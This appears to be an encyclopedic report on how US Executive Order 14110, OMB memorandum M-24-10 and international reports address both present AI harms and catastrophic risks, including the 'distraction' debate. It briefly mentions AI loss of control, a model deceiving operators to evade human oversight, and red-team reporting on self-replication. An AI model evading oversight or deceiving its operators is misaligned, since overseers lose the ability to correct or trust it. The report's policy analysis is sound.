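# Joint treatment of present and catastrophic AI risks in government orders and international reports

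## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the dispute over treating them together

Since October 2023, several governments and international bodies have issued documents on artificial intelligence (AI) that cover both the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and fraud, and the disasters that more capable systems might cause. These possible disasters include AI-aided biological weapons and a loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Three of the processes behind these documents began within eight days: the UN's advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November. An international scientific report on AI safety and a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI came later. All of them treat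 present harms and possible disasters as parts of one problem, an approach that may be called joint framing.

Researchers disagree about whether governments can address present harms and catastrophic AI risks well together. Many who work on AI safety think the two efforts support each other. Their critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Both sides had made most of their arguments by the end of 2023.

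### Two categories that overlap

Present harms are those that AI systems are causing or have already caused. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives an example from the Netherlands, where the tax administration relied on risk profiles created with AI to decide whom to suspect of fraud. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and demanded large sums back, pushing them into poverty.

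A catastrophic AI risk is a possible disaster caused by AI on a very large scale. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, gives the example of someone using a powerful AI system to engineer a new pandemic. Much of the literature discusses "existential risk", the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, which includes human extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a lower threshold in his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, counting severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic too.

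Present harms are defined by when they occur and catastrophic risks by their size, so the same kind of danger can be both. Criminals already break into computer systems, and AI can make break-ins faster and more frequent, while a much more capable system might help an attacker shut down infrastructure that a whole country depends on. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings of real people, are already used to make pornography of people without their consent. They are also a tool for the kind of disinformation that Bengio fears could destabilise democracies. Influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion by deception, range from a batch of false posts before a local vote to the large-scale propaganda and censorship that the Center for AI Safety lists among its catastrophic misuses.

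The pressure to replace expensive labour figures in arguments about both present harms and catastrophic risks. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, describes employers who lay people off from stable jobs and hire them back at lower pay to correct the output of automated systems. Brauner and Chan argue that if organisations keep giving in to this pressure, AI systems could come to control society's main productive, managerial and military capacities, and systems with goals at odds with human ones could then marginalise people or wipe them out.

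Present harms may also contribute to catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can magnify other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds an uncontrollable machine. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not measure them, so it shows only that the link is plausible.

### The distraction argument

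The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on catastrophic AI risk draws attention, money and law away from present harms. One of its best-known statements was a response to an open letter. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. More than 2,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the letter cited research by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all of whom rejected the letter. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published the four researchers' response on 31 March 2023.

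The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected that language about "powerful digital minds" misplaces responsibility, which belongs to the companies that build the systems. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose training data and model architectures, and hold companies liable in some way for their products' output.

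Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of publishing weak research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds mass surveillance and military misuse to the list of neglected problems, and argues that work on these would also help to prevent longer-term catastrophe. Soon after Bletchley, AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* contrasted the British prime minister's warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely with economic and physical threats that already fall hardest on vulnerable people. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender is still more concerned with the immediate risks.

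### The "address both" reply and the critics' rejoinder

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred AI professors signed it, along with company executives. Critics then argued more forcefully that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. Safety researchers answered that governments can and should address present harms and catastrophic risks together.

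Bengio considers the objection important but argues that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. He points out that nobody proposes ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He gives three further reasons. Both agendas need much the same regulation, oversight, audits and tests for potential harm. Discrimination by an AI system and the loss of control over one are both failures to make a system's goals match what society wants. And in mid-2023 he thought the alarm over extinction was speeding up the political discussion of AI regulation, and so doing more to address present harms than any earlier effort had.

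Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement on extinction, illustrate the point about shared causes with a health system that was meant to allocate care according to need but unintentionally discriminated against Black patients. Its designers had used past spending as a stand-in for need, and hospitals had historically spent less on those patients. Future systems might also do something their designers did not intend, with more at stake. Brauner and Chan concede, though, that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. Even where the causes overlap, the remedies may not, and an agency that audits welfare software for bias learns little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

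Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in a 2023 essay for Undark, reposted by The Wire Science, that society could in theory address both present harms and extinction risk, but that "in practice, money and attention are finite". He took the word "priority" in the statement on extinction risk as an acknowledgement of this. He judged promises to do both by what companies were willing to give up. Repairing present harms takes staff and other resources, he wrote, yet technology companies had just laid off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams, and the stock market had approved. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had signed the statement but had also warned that his company would leave Europe if EU rules became too burdensome. Calo expected that action against extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer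 science laboratories.

The dispute is partly about probability. Calo judged the risk of extinction to be low, based on the models of 2023. If he is right, nearly any money spent on it is wasted. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio says he would understand requests to keep quiet if the people making them had a strong argument that catastrophe is impossible. He says he has not heard one, and he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm from AI. He adds that both camps want public oversight of AI and that their infighting mainly helps those lobbying against regulation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and says critics dismiss the larger one too quickly.

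The rest of the dispute is about whether talk of existential risk causes neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction argument into steps: the talk must have some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect must pull effort away from present harms. Each step can fail. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment, and it would have raised both investment and alarm about extinction. The critics' case is stronger where executives resist regulation while advocating self-regulation, which the paper grants could well distract from current harms.

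### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one step of the argument, the effect on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each, some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential threats from AI, others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups saw different content in the same tone.

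Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Across the third experiment, they rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

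| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
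| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines shifted beliefs about existential risk in the expected direction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the seven estimates for those risks should be negative. Six are positive, although only one of those is significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which narrowly misses significance and is the study's best evidence for the critics. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so an effect among British people remains possible.

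*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the result in treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says only, in a University of Zurich news release, that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments recorded what people thought after reading five headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, the study measured public opinion, not government priorities. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a finance ministry has a limited budget and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, also concludes that the finding weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise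 and regulatory attention.

### Three levels and a sorting rule

Official documents are better evidence on that point, because governments leave a record of what they promised, ordered and paid for. The record has three levels. The text is what a document says. The mandate is what it obliges someone to do, by when and with what legal force. Implementation is what officials then did, funded or enforced.

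The attention a document gives a risk can differ from the action it requires. A declaration might give a paragraph each to discrimination and biological weapons without obliging anyone to act on either, and an order might discuss both at equal length but set deadlines for only one. Bengio's observation that recent legislative proposals tend to cover both short-term and long-term risks is about the text of those proposals, while Calo's objection is about mandates and implementation, so both could be right about the same law.

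To compare weight, this report also counts each provision as present, catastrophic or both, according to the danger its wording addresses. Among proposals from the 2023 dispute, the DAIR statement's demand that companies disclose their training data counts as present, since its signatories aimed it at exploitation and synthetic media already in circulation. The Center for AI Safety's suggestion to restrict access to dangerous models counts as catastrophic. Brauner and Chan's proposal for independent auditors counts as both, because the auditors would look for bias in facial recognition and for systems that subvert human control. A measure on cyberattacks or deepfakes also counts as both, unless its wording limits it to one category.

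Counting provisions gives a mild recommendation the same weight as a binding duty, so the tally describes only the text, and the mandate needs separate treatment. The label "both" also needs to be checked again at each level. For example, if a law requires audits for bias and for dangerous capabilities, but the agency in charge hires only biosecurity specialists, the provision covers both kinds of risk in its text and mandate but only catastrophic risk in its implementation.

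## What Executive Order 14110 said and whom it bound

Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It binds federal officials, who must carry it out within the powers that existing law gives them. A later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025.

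Two provisions limit the order's legal force. The definition of "agency" in Section 3(a) excludes regulators that Congress made independent of the president, so Biden could use the order to direct the Secretary of Labor but not the Federal Trade Commission. Section 13 makes the order subject to available funds and gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. For example, a tenant wrongly rejected by screening software could not have used the order to sue a department for missing its deadline to issue guidance on tenant screening.

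### The purpose clause and the eight principles

Biden begins the order by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen social harms such as fraud, bias, discrimination and disinformation. It could also displace workers and reduce their influence, weaken competition and endanger national security. Of these risks, only the one to national security could include a catastrophe, and the clause gives no example of one. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the order.

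The order then sets out eight principles. The first, that AI must be safe and secure, mentions dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Four others concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and the remaining three cover innovation and competition, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The strongest language is on civil rights, where Biden writes that his administration "cannot--and will not--tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. He describes this harm as having already happened in hiring, housing and healthcare. Someone who read only these opening pages would conclude that present harms mattered more to the White House than catastrophic risks.

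### The dual-use foundation model

The order brings in catastrophic risks through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in section 3(k). To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data instead of learning from labels that people have attached. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

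The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

- helping non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, by substantially lowering the barrier to entry;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

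The clause on evading human control is the closest the order comes to addressing loss of control. It plainly covers a model that deceives its operators, but its loose wording could also cover a tool that helps people hide their actions from a supervisor. No later provision repeats or explains the phrase.

A model stays within the definition even if its developer has added technical safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

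### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from every company developing a dual-use foundation model or showing an intent to develop one. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order bound the Secretary, and companies would be bound only once the Secretary required the reports.

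Companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, and how they kept those weights secure. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response.

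The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's possible self-replication or spread. Section 3(d) defines red-teaming broadly enough to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the interim list leaves out discrimination, so it did not cover a finding that a model ranked job applicants by race.

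Section 4.2 also did not require companies to run any tests, reach a given level of safety or hold back a release. The reports went to the government, not the public, and the list of what they had to contain did not mention training data, which the DAIR statement had said companies should disclose.

### The computing thresholds

Officials cannot tell from outside whether a model meets the definition in section 3(k), because dangerous abilities show up only in testing. Computing power is easier to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and set computing-power thresholds that would apply until then.

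The reporting requirement generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

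The numbers for models and clusters fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

which is about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a cluster that sustained a third of it would need about 35 days. The cluster threshold thus picked out machines that could train a reportable general model in weeks.

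The biological threshold does not match the cluster threshold in the same way. The same cluster at full speed would pass 10²³ operations in less than 17 minutes. A cluster a thousandth as fast, too small to report, could train a reportable biological model in 11.6 days. The government would have learned of such a model only if its developer had reported it. The biological threshold also fits section 3(k) awkwardly, since a model that has learned mostly from genetic sequences hardly works "across a wide range of contexts". Section 4.2(b) nevertheless applied the interim reporting duty to any model above the threshold.

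A threshold based on computing power does little about present harms. Systems like the Dutch tax administration's risk profiles and the health algorithm that discriminated against Black patients need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. Discrimination depends on what data a system learns from and how an organisation uses its results, so a small program can discriminate as much as a large one.

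### The rest of section 4

Commerce also had 90 days to propose rules for US cloud companies, this time under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The rules would require cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Commerce had 180 days to propose further rules requiring the companies to ensure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identity.

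Other tasks concerned weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating the relevant models. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The White House science office had 180 days to draw up a framework under which companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules would screen orders for dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require recipients of their funding to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

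Section 4.5 covers synthetic content, including deepfakes. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect it, and to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people. Guidance was to follow. The section did not require companies to label anything, and its labelling instructions were for federal agencies and their own publications. Biden ordered research and advice on this present harm, although he had found a statute that could force companies to report on biological weapons.

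### Workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and government use

Most of the provisions on present harms are in sections 6 to 10. The table lists the main ones, with the verb that determines how strongly each one binds. Deadlines run from 30 October 2023 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Section | Who | Verb | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, workers | Secretary of Labor | shall | publish best practices for employers on AI and workers' well-being | 180 days |
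| | Heads of agencies | shall consider | encouraging those practices in their programmes | none |
| | Secretary of Labor | shall | issue guidance that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay for all hours worked | none |
| 7, civil rights | Attorney General | shall | have the heads of federal civil-rights offices meet about algorithmic discrimination | 90 days |
| | Attorney General | shall | report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons | 365 days |
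| | Secretaries of Health and of Agriculture | shall | publish a plan and guidance on automated decisions about public benefits | 180 days |
| | Secretary of Housing | shall | issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | 180 days |
| | Two regulators of housing finance and consumer credit | encouraged to consider | requiring firms to check their lending models for bias | none |
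| 8, consumers, patients and students | Independent regulators | encouraged to consider | using their full powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy | none |
| | Secretary of Health | shall | set up a programme to record clinical errors that result from AI | 365 days |
| | Secretary of Education | shall | develop guidance on AI in education | 365 days |
| | Federal Communications Commission | encouraged to consider | acting against robocalls that use AI | none |
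| 9, privacy | Director of the budget office | shall | evaluate how agencies handle personal data bought from brokers | none |
| | Secretary of Commerce | shall | write guidelines on differential privacy | 365 days |
| 10, government use | Director of the budget office | shall | issue guidance with minimum safeguards for agencies' AI | 150 days |
| | Director of the budget office | shall | develop a means of aligning AI contracts with that guidance | 180 days after the guidance |

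Differential privacy is a method for sharing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about a single member.

The order uses "encouraged" mostly for independent regulators, which have the most direct power over several present harms. In section 8(a) they are only "encouraged, as they deem appropriate, to consider" using their authority. Biden could not order them to act, and he used the same verb for them in section 4, on the security of critical infrastructure. He did have authority over the Attorney General and the Secretary of Health, yet he asked the Attorney General only to "consider" training state prosecutors to handle discrimination by automated systems (section 7), and the Secretary only to "consider" steps to help health providers comply with civil-rights law (section 8). The limits on his authority therefore explain part of the softer wording, and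 the rest was the administration's choice.

Section 10 contains the order's firmest protection against present harms. It required the Office of Management and Budget to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these would include checking data quality, looking for and reducing discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and giving them human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against them. A federal agency using risk profiles as the Dutch tax administration did would very probably have had to follow these practices. They did not cover national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum.

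### Binding duties on private companies

Only section 4 led to new requirements for private companies. Section 4.2 required the reports on models and clusters and led to the proposed rules for cloud companies. Section 4.3 instructed officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure.

The nearest equivalents for present harms were less direct. Section 10 could reach companies through their contracts to sell AI to the government. Section 7 directed the Secretary of Labor to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. Section 6's guidance on working hours restated a duty that employers already had under the Fair Labor Standards Act. The strongest proposal for private lenders, a requirement to check lending models for bias, depended on two regulators who could decline to impose it.

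The difference is clearest in two tasks due by 28 January 2024. Commerce had to require the developers of the largest models to hand over their test results, while the Justice Department had to hold a meeting of civil-rights officials.

This is good evidence for the critics who make the distraction argument, but companies already had duties concerning present harms. The Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord to discriminate whether or not software does the screening, and the order states that using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". Much of section 7 therefore told officials to explain and enforce existing laws. No comparable body of law applied to a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen, so officials who wanted even basic information had to create a duty to provide it. Counting only the new duties would therefore understate how much the law as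 a whole addressed present harms. Still, the critics had asked for new rules, such as compulsory disclosure and liability, and the order included neither.

### Counting the requirements

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 requirements that the order placed on more than 50 federal agencies and other entities. Safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and CBRN threats together account for 23 of them, or 15 per cent. Hiring and keeping AI specialists in the federal government accounts for 21, or 14 per cent, more than any other single topic. Those specialists could have worked on either present or catastrophic risks.

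The post's text says section 4 has the most requirements, but one of its chart captions gives the most to section 5, on innovation, and section 10. Stanford HAI also published a line-by-line tracker, which lists 36 requirements in section 5 and 30 in section 4, so the caption is right at least about section 5.

The number of tasks in each section depends on how one divides the text. Public Citizen's *EO on AI*, a spreadsheet from a US consumer-advocacy group, lists almost as many tasks in section 4 as Stanford's count does, but only half as many in section 5. By Public Citizen's count, section 4 has the most tasks. The table compares the two counts; a time-boxed requirement is one with a completion date.

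| Section | Requirements, Stanford HAI | Time-boxed share | Tasks, Public Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, safety and security | 30 | 90% | 28 |
| 5, innovation and competition | 36 | 72% | 18 |
| 6, workers | 6 | 50% | 5 |
| 7, civil rights | 14 | 64% | 12 |

Half of the privacy requirements in section 9 had deadlines, compared with 72 per cent of requirements across the whole order. Nearly all of the order's deadlines fell within a year.

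Stanford HAI warns that raw counts do not give the full picture because requirements differ greatly in scale and complexity. Demanding the safety records of the country's leading AI developers counts as one requirement, and so does considering an update to a list of skills for exchange visitors. The share of requirements with deadlines in each area is more informative. Earlier research by the Stanford group found that, under previous orders on AI, agencies could be shown to have carried out a considerably higher proportion of tasks with deadlines than of those without. If that held again, the tasks on workers and privacy would be more likely to lapse than those on safety. The post suggests a more charitable reading, in which safety needed information quickly while areas such as civil rights needed continuing work that no single deadline would suit. Both readings may be correct, since continuing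 work is also easier to neglect.

Comparing the sections by length gives a different impression from comparing them by deadlines. Section 4 takes up about eight pages of the Federal Register, as do sections 6 to 9 combined, which cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

Of the 30 requirements in section 4 of the order, 14 concern only catastrophic risks: the Energy Department's tools for testing models, the reporting duties and their thresholds, the measures on CBRN weapons, the inquiry into models whose weights anyone can download, and the security reviews of federal data. The other 16 concern both catastrophic risks and present harms, because they deal with cyberattacks, infrastructure, synthetic content or general standards that could apply to either. None of the 20 requirements in sections 6 and 7 addresses catastrophic risks.

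Biden therefore put the agendas side by side more often than he combined them. The best example of a shared tool is the work he assigned to NIST, whose guidance on generative AI and red-teaming could cover both bias and biosecurity. The order also has a few cross-references. For instance, the Secretary of Health had to consider risks found under section 4 when planning how to regulate AI in drug development. NIST's tasks fit Bengio's argument that both agendas need much the same audits and tests. Most of the rest of the order fits Brauner and Chan's concession that the work sometimes differs. For example, biosecurity officials would screen DNA orders while housing officials wrote about tenant screening, and neither group needed the other's expertise.

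### Early reactions and the dispute over the draft

Some early commentators welcomed the order's breadth. Stanford HAI called it worth celebrating but said its success would depend on implementation. Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), an opinion piece from a US philanthropic organisation, praised the order's ambition in setting safety standards while supporting workers, but described the signing as only a beginning.

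A more hostile argument began in December 2023 over who had written section 4. Politico reported that researchers from the RAND Corporation, a large US think tank, had been "a driving force" behind the new reporting requirements. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the story's headline and summary as *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023). RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

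Moskovitz supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to existential risk from AI. Some RAND employees worried that the think tank had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas, according to an interview with Politico's reporter in Digital Future Daily's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance by recommending key provisions in the first place, and had become an "influence operation".

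In September 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee posted a critical letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Citing Politico, the letter states that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. It adds that the order contains all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023.

RAND did not deny taking part. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. According to the Senate letter, RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Fox News that its researchers had offered technical expertise on request and that Matheny, who had worked in the Biden White House before he joined the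 think tank, had "no role" in crafting the order. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said in a later Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

These accounts agree that RAND contributed to section 4 but differ about how much. They are less independent than their number suggests, because most of the accusations repeat a single Politico investigation. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Fox News cites the order's sentence that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks" as an example of an effective altruist goal. That sentence directly follows a warning about fraud, discrimination, job losses and national security, and almost anyone who wanted to regulate AI could have written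 it. The match with the six recommendations is more specific, but agreement alone does not show who persuaded whom.

Nothing in the reporting shows that RAND's work on section 4 took anything away from the sections on present harms, which the distraction argument would need to establish. The civil-rights provisions had their origins in earlier Biden policies, such as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and a February 2023 order on racial equity, both of which Biden cites in the order. But the section that RAND reportedly influenced most is the one that imposed duties on companies, and nobody has reported a comparable effort to write compulsory duties for employers, landlords or lenders.

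## How Executive Order 14110 was carried out, 2023 to January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days. Its longest deadline was 540 days, so some tasks were not yet due when Donald Trump revoked it, though agencies had finished much of the early work. Biden had placed the order's hardest duties on companies whose models might contribute to a catastrophe, but the reporting duty for companies never became a final regulation. The most detailed binding rules that followed the order instead dealt mainly with present harms and applied to the government's own AI.

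### The budget office's memorandum

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published six weeks after the order, found that agencies had no government-wide guidance on how to acquire and use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued some on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. That guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, binds agencies in their own use of AI but gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

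OMB's memorandum M-24-10 rested on two laws as well as the order. In 2020 and again in 2022, Congress had told OMB to write such guidance, and those laws define "agency" more broadly than the order does. The memorandum therefore covered independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, at least when they used AI themselves.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the OMB memorandum's safeguards to a decade of work by researchers, campaigners and companies on discrimination, which had already produced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Sorelle Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so this is partly an insider's account, but readers can check the similarities in wording that the paper points out.

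OMB created two categories of AI that needed extra safeguards. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An appendix listed 14 groups of purposes for each category, and OMB presumed that any system used for a listed purpose belonged in the corresponding category.

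OMB wrote that no system was too simple to be covered by its rules, whereas the order's reporting duty applied only to models that needed enormous computing power. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a health-risk score at the Department of Veterans Affairs that uses logistic regression, a statistical method far older than today's language models.

The rights-impacting category concerns present harms. The safety-impacting category is broader, and its appendix includes AI whose failure could be catastrophic, such as systems that control nuclear reactors or electrical grids or help develop hazardous biological agents. M-24-10 governed only AI that agencies used, so it did not address the risk that a commercial model might help someone outside government build a weapon. Biden issued the separate memorandum on national security systems in October 2024, and a companion framework set minimum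 practices for riskier uses of AI in those systems.

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories and six more to rights-impacting AI alone. Agencies had to adopt them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. There were three ways round this:

- An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular system, which OMB would not renew.
- Its chief AI officer, a post that every agency had to fill, could waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.
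- The same officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a system on OMB's lists did not really meet the definition.

Officers had to report waivers and exemptions to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, publish a summary with reasons. They could not delegate the decision to grant either one, but they were judging their own agencies' systems.

### A benefits system under the memorandum

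Suppose a federal agency uses software to help decide who qualifies for a disability payment. If the software only compares an applicant's income with a legal limit, M-24-10 does not apply, because OMB excluded systems that only follow rules written by people. If the software has learned from past cases to predict who qualifies, and staff rely on its predictions, it counts as AI. Eligibility for important government benefits is on OMB's list, so the agency must presume that the software is rights-impacting.

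The agency begins with an impact assessment, in which it has to say what the system is for and how the agency will measure the benefit, for instance by shorter waiting times. It also has to identify the people most affected, describe possible failures, and document where the data came from and whether they represent the applicants. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the system.

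OMB adds in a footnote that the quantity a model learns to predict should adequately represent the outcome the agency wants. The American health system that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need did not meet this standard. A disability model trained on officials' past approvals could fail in much the same way, by copying their errors.

The agency must next test the system in conditions close to real use. Someone who did not help develop it must then review the evidence. Because the system affects rights, the agency must also check whether data such as a postcode could act as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It must compare accuracy across demographic groups and reduce any disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination. If it cannot reduce them enough, it must stop using the system for decisions, as far as the law allows. It must also consult the communities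 affected, perhaps by holding public hearings or asking disabled applicants to try the service.

After launch, the agency monitors the system and retests and reviews it at least once a year. It trains staff to interpret the output and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contradictory evidence. It describes the system in a public inventory. The agency must tell rejected applicants that AI contributed to the decision and how to contact the agency. Where practicable, applicants must be able to have a person reconsider the case or to choose a human decision from the start.

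The protections are weaker if the agency uses AI to look for fraud, as the Dutch tax administration did. The agency does not have to offer an opt-out or consult the person under investigation, and it may delay telling them. It must still notify people of an adverse decision and offer a remedy where practicable. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to a related exception for "sensitive law enforcement" information, because police use of facial recognition and predictive software has often done harm.

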